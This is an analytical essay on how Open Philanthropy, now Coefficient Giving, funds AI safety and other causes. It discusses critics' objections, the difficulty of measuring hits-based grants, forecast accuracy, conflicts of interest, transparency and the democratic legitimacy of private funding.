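Jacobin's most damaging charge is that much technical safety research also makes AI more capable. It cites interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and training with human feedback. If this is right, some grants speed up the technology they are meant to make safe, and a larger budget would do more harm as well as more good. Some people in effective altruism make the same criticism. It applies less to policy work or to defences against pandemics, so it counts against particular grants more than the whole portfolio. Jacobin also says that the money circulates within a small community, which is mainly a question of who checks the funder's judgement.

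### Too little for AI, and the $1 billion for GiveWell

The July 2026 announcement of $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations drew the opposite complaint. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called it a bad decision, arguing that AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes would give a much higher return than global health over ten years.

Diminishing returns don't fully answer this. AI safety was already due to receive about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving that year, so adding GiveWell's $1 billion would have doubled its funding. By the organisation's rule of thumb, doubling a field's funding halves the good done by the next dollar. Someone who thinks the next AI dollar does ten times as much good as GiveWell's would still want to move the whole $1 billion, since the last dollar moved would do at least five times as much good. People who expect transformative AI within a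 few years also have reason to hurry, and the new promises to GiveWell cover 2027 and 2028, which may be among the years they consider most important.

Other readers replied that the donors had far more money than this, and that Moskovitz had written about raising budgets in every category in 2026. The critic was much less opposed to the grant if it didn't take money from the other causes. In the long run it must take some, since Good Ventures can spend each dollar only once. But Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main obstacle in AI and biosecurity, and a larger budget doesn't help until someone can find and assess the grants. The critics' case would be stronger if they could name good AI projects that Coefficient Giving turned down for lack of money. The belief that a dollar spent on AI does ten times as much good is also one of the guesses that vary by a factor of hundreds.

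Supporters of global health also had doubts. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) calls the gift outstanding in itself, but raises the concern that budgets for bed nets and vitamin A now depend on the wealth of AI investors and on beliefs about AI timelines. The two largest funders in effective altruism rely on the same volatile source of money. The writer advises people who give thousands of dollars to keep supporting GiveWell, and people who give millions to build up other organisations that could use the next wave of donations. The writer runs a fund for health charities and discloses an interest in this advice.

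One practical question was whether GiveWell could spend so much so quickly. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and projects that the year's total will approach or exceed $1 billion. Some people had previously underestimated GiveWell, assuming that it would run out of good grants at $500–600 million. But by 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations that year, worth about $373 million according to Reid, so well over half of the $1 billion remained with a month to go. GiveWell can still recommend grants from the remainder later, but the delay weakens the argument that health can absorb sudden increases much more easily than AI can.

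Coefficient Giving will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself, some of them through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The partnership will support only programmes that meet GiveWell's funding bar, and the Global Fund already works with national malaria programmes. This arrangement should make it easier to spend large sums well, but it does less for small health charities with untested ideas. Those charities take more staff time per dollar and most of them fail, though a few might develop something as useful as the bed net.

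## Whether anyone can tell if the bets are paying off

A hits-based funder expects most of its grants to fail, so it is hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck. This limits how far results can settle the dispute over whether AI safety gets too much money or too little.

Suppose a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of being a hit. The chance of no hits is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, compared with 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% if each grant has only a 1% chance. Twenty failures should therefore lower our opinion of the funder, but about one in eight funders with a 10% hit rate would have the same record. We learn even less from a single success, because the chance of exactly one hit is 27% at the higher rate and 17% at the lower one. A funder with a 1% hit rate would need to make about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. Even if we knew the hit rate, we wouldn't know whether the money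 was well spent, since that also depends on how much good each hit does.

AI safety grants are even harder to judge because their outcomes are not independent. Suppose 20 grants all rely on one assumption about how AI will develop. The assumption has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is, all 20 grants succeed. Each grant still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that none succeeds is 90%, and making 1,000 such grants would not lower it.

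Nobody can observe whether the grants lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe. If they cut it from 10% to 9%, that would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise only from 90% to 91%. A century without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the grants had helped.

### Forecasts of what grantees would do

Open Philanthropy's staff can at least check whether their predictions about grantees come true. They attached predictions to many grants, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

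Prieto first checked whether staff forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Staff did reasonably well, except on events they gave more than a 90% chance. Only slightly more than half of those happened, though there were just eight.

Calibration isn't enough, because someone can achieve it by saying 50% every time if half of the events happen. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, the average of

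(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. They had a fair sense of how uncertain they were, but they were not much better than chance at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that this was because they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

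This is a little discouraging for a funder that hopes to pick out rare successes. But the scores cover only grants that staff approved, so they don't show how well staff distinguished good applicants from those they rejected.

The scores may also overstate the staff's accuracy. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. About half of the scored predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. These longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the others, but staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. GiveWell later examined 198 of the 660 forecasts it made about its grants between 2021 and 2023. It judged its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do before the exercise was useful.

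The larger problem is that most of these predictions are about milestones. A research group can hire everyone it promised to hire without making AI any safer. Long-range forecasts would be more relevant, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find.

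Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, is precise enough to check. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that it felt very bold, and think it now looks accurate or even conservative. But a single forecast is hard to grade. If the technology arrives in time, a forecast of exactly 10% will get a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A 1% forecast would score 0.98, so Karnofsky would still have done better than people who thought the chance negligible. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the grants he based on it did any good.

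### Outside attempts to measure results

Eight months after Karnofsky published his essay on hits-based giving, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who could test the approach. Wildeford liked the idea but worried that without good selection it would amount to giving at random. Wildeford suggested, for example, taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their greatest hits and dividing it by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor households, Wildeford would have been "pretty convinced".

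The study would have provided a count of attempts, which Karnofsky's historical examples lacked. In March 2017 a volunteer took on a revised version, in which judges would rank 40 grants without knowing who had made them. By August Wildeford had concluded that the study wasn't feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed typically began after 2000.

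A single programme is easier to examine. Between 2013 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States, which has around 2 million people in prisons and jails. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) assumed that spending $2–20 billion would have a 1–10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25–75%. He estimated that a year of healthy life would cost between $1,300 and $290,000, compared with $90 to $800 for the Against Malaria Foundation. Since the ranges don't overlap, he concluded that malaria nets were the better choice even though both estimates were very uncertain.

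Sempere first reported a cost of $76,000 per healthy year for criminal justice reform, which was the average of cost divided by benefit across many simulated cases. Commenters pointed out that cases with tiny benefits have a huge effect on such an average, much as an extreme ratio does in the two-envelopes problem. He corrected the figure to $8,160 by dividing the average cost by the average benefit, which is about 33 times the equivalent $245 for bed nets. For closing Rikers, a large jail in New York, the corrected figure was $837, not much more than his $690 for cash transfers to poor households.

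The main model leaves out any crimes that released prisoners commit and the money governments save on prisons. Sempere said he didn't know the research on incarceration well. More importantly, he calculated what a funder should have expected from the grants but did not measure what they achieved. A supporter of the programme could reply that its main purpose was to build a movement, whose greatest victories might come later.

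Open Philanthropy's staff had reached a similar conclusion by a smaller margin. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said in 2020 that staff estimated it was about a quarter as good as GiveWell's charities, though she thought the estimates left out a lot. Karnofsky had reported "hints of impact" from the programme in his review of 2018. Both judgements could be right, since a programme can achieve something and still do less good than spending the same money on bed nets.

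By mid-2019 Open Philanthropy had written that GiveWell's charities were increasingly hard to beat, yet it went on to give criminal justice reform another $100 million. It used half of this to launch the programme as an independent organisation, Just Impact, in 2021, and then still called the cause important and broadly underfunded. Sempere suggested that staff may not have wanted to cut off charities abruptly, or to end a bet built around one person. The forecasting system did not prevent the delay in leaving the field, perhaps because staff tended to make predictions about individual grants and not about whether to stay.

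Criminal justice reform was relatively easy to evaluate, because people can count years spent in prison and compare them with years of healthy life. Even so, Sempere's corrected estimate differed from the staff's by a factor of about eight.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) had already tried to assess grants closer to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund is a separate funder that makes much smaller grants, some for work on AI. After brief online searches, Sempere judged that 11 of 23 grants had gone at least as well as expected and six had not. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met expectations could therefore be from 48% to 74%. When he followed up on some of the grants he had found little about, he learned that the recipients had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

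One $39,000 grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The average number of views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he couldn't tell whether any viewers had become researchers or donors as a result. Counting successful grants, as he did, also gives a huge success the same weight as a modest one, although hits-based giving depends on the huge ones.

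### Claimed hits and admitted misses

Coefficient Giving presents its bets on protein design, housing reform and cage-free campaigns as hits. All three led to real achievements, but a funder should take credit only for what would not have happened without its money.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker had struggled to get sustained funding for designing proteins with machine learning, which was then unproven. The laboratory went on to build tools that many protein designers now use, and Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was already a leader in the field, however, so the prize is better evidence of his ability than of what the grant added. Researchers at Google DeepMind shared the prize for using AI to predict protein structures, which suggests that someone else might have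 built similar design tools before long. The grant may have made the tools available a few years earlier, which could still matter a great deal if they lead to new vaccines.

Open Philanthropy was also the first major funder of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, an early grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who volunteered as an activist, to work on housing full-time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped pass a law allowing blocks of flats near frequent public transport. In New York, city planners expect zoning reforms to produce 80,000 homes over 15 years. Berger writes that Open New York, another grantee, played an important role, but doesn't say how likely the reforms were to pass without it. If the group raised their chance of passing by 10 percentage points,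 it deserves credit for 8,000 of the expected homes. If it raised the chance by 50 points, it deserves credit for 40,000. High rents might eventually have produced a similar movement without this funding, though earlier attempts at reform had repeatedly failed.

The cage-free campaigns are the most convincing of the three. When Open Philanthropy began funding this work in 2016, the largest groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year, and most focused on persuading consumers. Within a few years, campaigns had won pledges from more than 2,700 food companies, affecting over 250 million birds a year. With so few other donors, it is hard to see who else would have paid for campaigns on this scale. But the companies might have changed later on their own, and Bollard's early estimate assumed only that campaigns brought their pledges forward by five years. In 2016 Wildeford thought the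 work might count as a hit if companies kept their promises without much more spending on campaigns.

Funders can also count the same success more than once. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy mentioned its support for clinical trials of the R21 malaria vaccine among developments in which it had played a "(sometimes modest) role". If four funders were each necessary for a trial, each can truthfully say that the trial would not have happened without its support, but adding up their claims would count the vaccine's benefit four times.

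The misses need the same scrutiny. Coefficient Giving says research on gene drives, which spread genetic changes through wild mosquito populations, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. That bet could still become a hit. After COVID-19, Open Philanthropy also paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but Congress never authorised most of the proposed funding. The advocacy failed, though it may have been a good bet at the time if it had even a small chance of securing billions of dollars. Many science grants also ended without much effect on their fields. Berger adds that Open Philanthropy was slow to fund work on lead poisoning even though its first investigations had looked very promising, a mistake that wouldn't appear in a list of failed grants.

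None of these hits or misses is an AI safety grant. Baker's laboratory does use AI, but it uses it to design medicines and vaccines. The internal reviews that staff completed in 2018 covered criminal justice reform and farm animals, not AI.

The early technical grants disappointed Berger, but he says that early support for people and organisations in AI safety had a surprisingly large return, in that the field is now much larger and better able to help companies and policymakers. That support plausibly helped build the field, since there were few other funders, but the field's size is only an indirect sign that AI has become safer.

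### What an AI grant can show in the meantime

A funder can use interim results more confidently if it has worked out beforehand how they should lead to safer AI. Cotra, who later ran the technical grants, told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy often had not done this between 2015 and 2022. It based most decisions on simple considerations, such as whether a good researcher cared about AI safety. Staff had not spelled out, for instance, how interpretability research would produce a method that could help stop AI systems from taking over. Cotra found this understandable, because such a plan takes a great deal of work and a sensible funder would probably still fund several approaches after making one. But without a plan, staff can't easily tell whether a disappointing grant failed because the research went badly or because it was never likely to help.

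One useful sign is that other people rely on the research. From late 2023 Cotra ran a much narrower programme that gave about $25 million to projects testing what AI agents could do. She specified what a good test would look like and pressed applicants to make their tasks harder and more realistic. By March 2025 the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the tests to assess whether AI could help with cyberattacks or pandemics. This is better evidence than citation counts, because these organisations can act on what they learn.

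A popular test can still mislead the funder. It may reveal a danger that nobody acts on, or give developers a target for making the next system more capable. Many tests also become obsolete quickly as AI improves.

Published findings raise a similar problem. Open Philanthropy funded the groups behind two papers on whether AI could help people cause a pandemic. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other found that existing models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Berger and Oehlsen reasonably see such disagreement as a strength. But Politico discussed the two papers together, so a funder that measured success by press coverage would have counted both as successes even if one was wrong.

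The number of people trained is easier to count but can be just as misleading. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety. If 60 would have done so anyway, the programme has brought in 20 people. If half of those 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the field has gained 10 people. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in 2026, while the field is mainly short of experienced mentors, managers and grantmakers. A new junior researcher may therefore often take a job that someone else could have done.

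The MATS fellowship programme publishes more about its results than most programmes do. In a 2025 survey of how it had helped former fellows, 123 replied, of whom 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one candidate get a job ahead of another. Successful fellows were probably more likely to reply, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

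Speed may matter more than numbers if transformative AI is close. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes an earlier survey in which 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are still the alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

Researchers could make a better comparison without running a new experiment. Most programmes are heavily oversubscribed and score their applicants, so researchers could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Thomas-Walters suggests checking how many in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Since each cohort is small, several programmes would probably have to combine their data. Such a study could show whether a fellowship changes people's careers, but not whether someone equally good would otherwise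 have filled the jobs they take.

Policies are even harder to credit to a grant. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser lists concrete progress that arguably includes government AI safety institutes, a draft European code of practice, companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He attributes most of it to dozens of people who worked for years, mainly behind the scenes. If he is right, no single grant caused any of these changes, and a grant that paid for early work may have mattered without leaving clear evidence.

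Policy campaigns can also provoke opposition. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Berger was surprised by how strongly opponents of AI safety rules organised that year, and he wondered whether advocates had gone too far and contributed to the backlash. Counting only the bills a campaign got through a legislature would leave out any backlash it caused.

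An AI law could pass exactly as its supporters hoped and still make a catastrophe more likely. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained that for many possible goals, staff didn't know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might give an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards. Staff therefore put some of the grant money into research on which goals were worth pursuing.

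## Accountability for bets that outsiders cannot check

Even when nobody can tell for years whether a grant has worked, outsiders can ask how the funder chose it, who stood to gain and who had a chance to object. Hits-based giving makes it harder to get answers. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky described the ideal hit as an important idea that most people do not yet accept, with little supporting evidence that a stranger could assess. He expected many outsiders to see such a grant as a poor decision made inside an intellectual bubble.

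### When a good grant is supposed to look bad

A funder could use this description to dismiss any critic. But even if good grants usually look bad, looking bad isn't a sign that a grant is good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible grants are good, and outsiders dislike 90 of the good ones and 855 of the other 900. The chance that a grant they dislike is good is then 90 ÷ 945, or 9.5%, compared with 10% for a grant picked at random, so the funder learns very little from their disapproval.

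Karnofsky feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid grants that were complicated to explain, so he did not promise to justify every grant fully in writing. Causes that are easy to explain tend to have broad appeal, so a funder that kept to them would miss neglected ones. His example was policy for keeping the economy stable, which he thought was neglected partly because it was so hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore had its specialists recommend grants in internal documents, and other staff wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

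He still wanted readers to be able to learn the main arguments for and against a decision, its key premises, how staff had reached it, and what a reader could do to become confident that it was right or wrong. A funder that met this demanding standard could not easily use the difficulty of its work as an excuse, but meeting it depends on the funder writing about the decision.

Tuna takes much the same view as Karnofsky did. She told Stanford PACS that a philanthropist is "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet". The word "yet" is optimistic for AI safety, because some decisions there may never get a clear test.

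### Friends, housemates and OpenAI

Karnofsky also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and echo chambers. He was friends with many people in effective altruism, shared a house with some of them, and valued their advice more than most people's. If a few projects account for most of the good that a funder does, he argued, a rule that stopped friends from advising him or seeking money might cost the funder one of those few. He proposed several safeguards instead:

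- Staff always disclose relevant ties to the people making the decision.
- They look for people who disagree, and for the best counterarguments.
- Where practical, key staff learn the most important issues themselves and don't rely on friends' judgement.
- They ask how their relationships might be distorting their views.
- They consult colleagues who have no such ties.

These are sensible, but Karnofsky did not adopt a stricter rule that would have left decisions on grants to a grantmaker's friends to someone else. The rule would have had smaller drawbacks than he feared, because the grantmaker could still listen to those friends' ideas.

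Even mild favouritism can do damage. Suppose a stranger's project would do 100 units of good and a friend's would do 80, but the grantmaker overrates the friend's project by 50%. The friend's project then scores 120 and gets the money. Reasonable estimates of an AI safety grant's value differ by a factor of hundreds, so nobody would notice an error of 50%.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how far disclosure can help. The grant was for $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its website that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

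Readers could therefore allow for these ties when they judged the grant, but they couldn't tell whether anyone without such ties had argued against it, or how hard. The grant is still controversial because OpenAI became one of the companies racing to build more powerful AI. A funder with no ties to OpenAI might have made the same choice, but it would have been easier to believe that it chose on the merits.

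When Coefficient Giving rewrote the essay in 2025, it left out the list of safeguards and the passages on written justification, conflicts of interest and echo chambers. Staff may well still follow the safeguards. But the circumstances that create conflicts of interest remain, because Coefficient Giving still wants grantmakers to build "high-trust relationships" with the best-informed people in their fields and looks for applicants with strong track records. In a small field, those applicants are often people the grantmakers already know.

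### What outsiders can read about a grant

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally wrote in depth about most of its grants, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. Karnofsky (2016) announced the end of that practice and gave several reasons in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*.

One obstacle to publishing the reasoning was the time it took. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk, with help from many colleagues, yet the posts gave only a broad outline of the case. Publishing could also do harm. In policy work, opponents could use the details to anticipate what a grantee would do next, and staff might face harassment. On AI, he worried that some readers would see Open Philanthropy as an enemy of technology and others would see it as obsessed with technology.

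He also saw less benefit in publishing. GiveWell has to show its reasoning because it exists to make recommendations to the public, whereas Open Philanthropy's main task was to give money away well. A general audience that couldn't see the full case seldom offered useful criticism, so he relied mostly on the communities that knew each subject best.

This argument is partly circular, since people can't usefully criticise reasoning they haven't seen. Relying on the best-informed people is also a problem in AI safety, because many of them work for organisations that Open Philanthropy funds or hope to receive its money. They may know what is wrong with a grant but have good reason not to mention it.

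Karnofsky planned to keep publishing the date, amount and recipient of nearly every grant, and to write in detail about those that best illustrated the organisation's thinking. He believed this would still be much more than other funders shared. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how communications staff drafted a public summary of the case for a grant, and how the person who had investigated the grant and made that case approved the wording.

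It is less clear how much Coefficient Giving publishes now. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that the organization's databases feature "the vast majority" of each fund's grants, usually within a few months, with rare exceptions for safety, privacy or sensitive political work. *Public Frequently Asked Questions* tells grantees that basic information about all grants, including the purpose and the rationale, goes on the website by default. The organization's privacy policy refers only to "many grants".

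Some people who follow Coefficient Giving's work report that its fund pages now show only selected grants. In March 2026, the page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, showed a total of more than 480 grants and had a section called "Featured Grants". That fits the complaint but doesn't prove it, since the other grants could be listed elsewhere.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with the *EA grants database*, which combines grants from different funders. Its maintainers can only collect what funders release, and the data can contain errors. One reader noticed that the smallest entries seemed to come from a data-processing mistake, which a maintainer then fixed. Incomplete records can also mislead critics, as may have happened with Jacobin's count of the 2025 grants.

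American tax law provides a partial check. A private foundation such as the Good Ventures Foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, although the return appears long after the decisions. But Coefficient Giving also recommends grants for other partners to make, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. These organisations hold money for many donors, and their returns don't show who recommended which grant.

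### Faster decisions and fewer approvals

In 2016, every grant needed approval from both Karnofsky and Tuna. Coefficient Giving reported that by September 2026, a typical grant for AI or biosecurity needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff had also shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants they considered clearly above the funding bar. For example, 12 days after their first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, they approved $10 million for him to help set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has approved at least one other grant within three days of receiving the proposal.

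In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said that it wanted to grow without becoming "too bureaucratic" to take new opportunities. Faster grantmaking helps applicants, who can hire sooner, and lets each grantmaker handle more grants. But the second approver may be the only person who can stop a mistake before the money is sent.

An example shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose a grantmaker can complete 20 grants a year with a thorough review, of which 2 are mistakes, or 30 with a quick one, of which 6 are mistakes. Each sound grant does 1 unit of good.

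| | Thorough review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound grants | 18 | 24 |
| Mistakes | 2 | 6 |
| Total good if mistakes only waste money | 18 | 24 |
| Total good if each mistake does 2 units of harm | 14 | 12 |

If mistakes only waste money, the quick review does more good for a funder with money to spare and too few staff, which Coefficient Giving says is its situation. Once a typical mistake does more than 1.5 units of harm, the thorough review is better. A fellowship for mathematicians is unlikely to do that much harm, but a badly judged campaign for an AI law might, so it would make sense to keep more approvals for policy work than for research and training. An estimate clearly above the bar isn't enough to justify a quick decision, because the investigator who made it may have overlooked the danger.

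The organisation that pays for a grant also carries out legal checks and formally approves it. When Good Ventures pays, the final decision belongs to donors who have mostly deferred to the staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she had cared most about global health. She came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI partly by watching the technology improve and partly by trusting the people closest to the work. She now thinks it especially important to let the best-informed people set the direction, even where their choices feel less intuitive to her. Her trust allowed Open Philanthropy to start early on AI, but it also makes her less likely to act as an independent check.

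### Shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies, because some important AI safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit firms. A funder that held shares in such a company could profit from rules that favoured the company, while also paying think tanks to advise governments on what the rules should be.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately donate any shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. The foundation will hold that interest instead, but it distributes bed nets and does not shape AI policy.

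Good Ventures could still benefit indirectly from the shares. If they produced $100 million for bed nets and Good Ventures then gave the charity $100 million less, it would be as well off as if it had kept them. For now this seems unlikely to matter much, since the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. Coefficient Giving has also reserved the right to choose other recipients later.

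Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The New York Times covered the investment in November 2026, when Anthropic went public, and *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of the article.

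Moskovitz also told the newspaper that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which a shareholder hoping for a higher price would not normally want. This is some evidence that the investment hasn't determined his views. But without knowing which nonprofit holds the shares, outsiders can't find out who controls them, or whether the proceeds will pay for work on AI policy. Naming the nonprofit would easily remove this doubt.

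Giving away shares also does not remove personal ties. A grantmaker who owns no part of an AI company may still have friends or former colleagues there.

### Private money and public decisions

Even if Coefficient Giving published everything and had no conflicts of interest, some critics would still object to two rich people having so much influence over how society deals with AI. The political theorist Rob Reich makes the general argument in *Just Giving* (2018). A company loses customers if it serves them badly and a politician can lose an election, but the public has no similar way to discipline a foundation. Taxpayers also help pay for its choices. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for every dollar given, the government loses that revenue, but the donor decides how the whole dollar is spent.

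Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that good results don't remove the problem. She is concerned that giving creates relationships in which some people depend on a donor's judgement about matters they should settle as equals. On this view, a donor could make AI safer and still have too much power over the rest of us. Karnofsky's preference for grants with few conditions partly addresses her concern for grantees, who can make their own plans, but does nothing for members of the public who will live with the results of those plans.

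Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar criticism of research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that a small and unrepresentative group has built much of the field on contested assumptions, including longtermism and a belief that technological progress is more or less inevitable. Because everyone faces the risks, Cremer and Kemp want many more people to have a say in defining them and deciding what to do. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, before publication, people had argued with her and Kemp about whether the paper might lose the two of them and their institutions funding. Fear of losing funding can discourage criticism even if a dominant funder never punishes critics.

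Worldview diversification answers only part of this complaint, because the donors and their staff still decide which outlooks qualify.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the resulting rules might benefit the largest AI companies. The offices chose to take the fellows, and elected officials could ignore their advice, but an office with little technical expertise may rely heavily on experts it does not have to pay.

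AI companies also spend money to influence policy, and they have a direct financial interest in the outcome. If philanthropists withdrew, lawmakers would hear relatively more from the companies. This is a good argument for some independent money in the debate, but it doesn't justify having so much of that money come from one couple.

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. Like Karnofsky, he values their freedom to pay for experiments that may take decades. He thinks this can be useful to a democracy because the public can decide, through its government, whether to adopt the experiments that work.

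Some AI grants fit Reich's defence well. Open Philanthropy paid for tests of what AI agents could do, and the American and British governments later chose to use some of them. Policy campaigns fit less well, because they try to influence the public's choice directly. The defence also depends on people being able to tell whether an experiment has worked, which may be impossible when its purpose is to prevent a disaster. And if transformative AI arrives within a few years, there will be little time for a long experiment or for a public decision afterwards.

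### More funders and better checks

Reich also values foundations for their variety, since many donors with different ideas can support things that a majority would overlook. Karnofsky held a similar view in 2016. He preferred that individuals pursue the ideas that excited them, with the better ideas gaining support over time, rather than everybody having to agree first. That is a good argument against both decisions by committee and the dominance of a field by one funder.

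Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects. If applicants can try three funders that judge independently, all three will reject only 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the good ones. But a harmful project also gets three chances. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. Having more funders is therefore most useful for criticism, research and training, where a bad project mainly wastes money. For projects that could do serious harm, funders need to warn each other.

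The gain is also smaller if the funders think alike or get their money from the same place. Chen names the OpenAI Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and employees of AI companies among the other sources of money for AI safety. Stan puts the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and links it to the stock market listings of two AI companies. A group that criticises an AI company might find it no easier to seek money from that company's staff than from Coefficient Giving.

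The largest new fund is Anthropic's. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic went public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, at which 5% is worth $75 billion, more than ten times what Coefficient Giving has granted since 2014. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, which addresses one objection to private money. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it does not have the disclosure duties of a private foundation. Its first suggested uses include helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it may not pay for much independent safety research.

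A large foundation could also give money to several smaller funders and let them choose the grants, which is called regranting. This brings in people with different contacts and tastes. So far the independent funds are very small. EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, an average of about $43,000 each. Coefficient Giving committed ten times the older fund's total to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. A regranter that depends on one foundation may also avoid grants that the foundation would dislike, unless it has a guaranteed budget for several years.

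Smaller funders aren't necessarily more open. EA Funds used to publish its managers' reasons for each grant but found the reports too time-consuming. It now publishes a database with each grant's recipient, amount and project summary. Some funds run competitions instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a review process for choosing projects from more than 100 proposals. The Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI companies, so this funding also has close ties to the companies. A competition lets people unknown to the funder apply on equal terms, but Karnofsky's worry about committees still applies, because reviewers who have to agree may reject the most unusual ideas.

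Publishing forecasts would take less work than publishing full explanations, because Coefficient Giving's staff already make them. Outsiders have seen overall accuracy scores, but they can't use those to check a particular decision. Staff could instead publish each forecast once its date had passed, with exceptions for sensitive grants. With that delay, a new organisation wouldn't have to tell recruits that its main funder gives it, say, a 30% chance of success. Grantmakers might respond by making safer or vaguer predictions, so someone independent would need to check the forecast questions as well as the answers.

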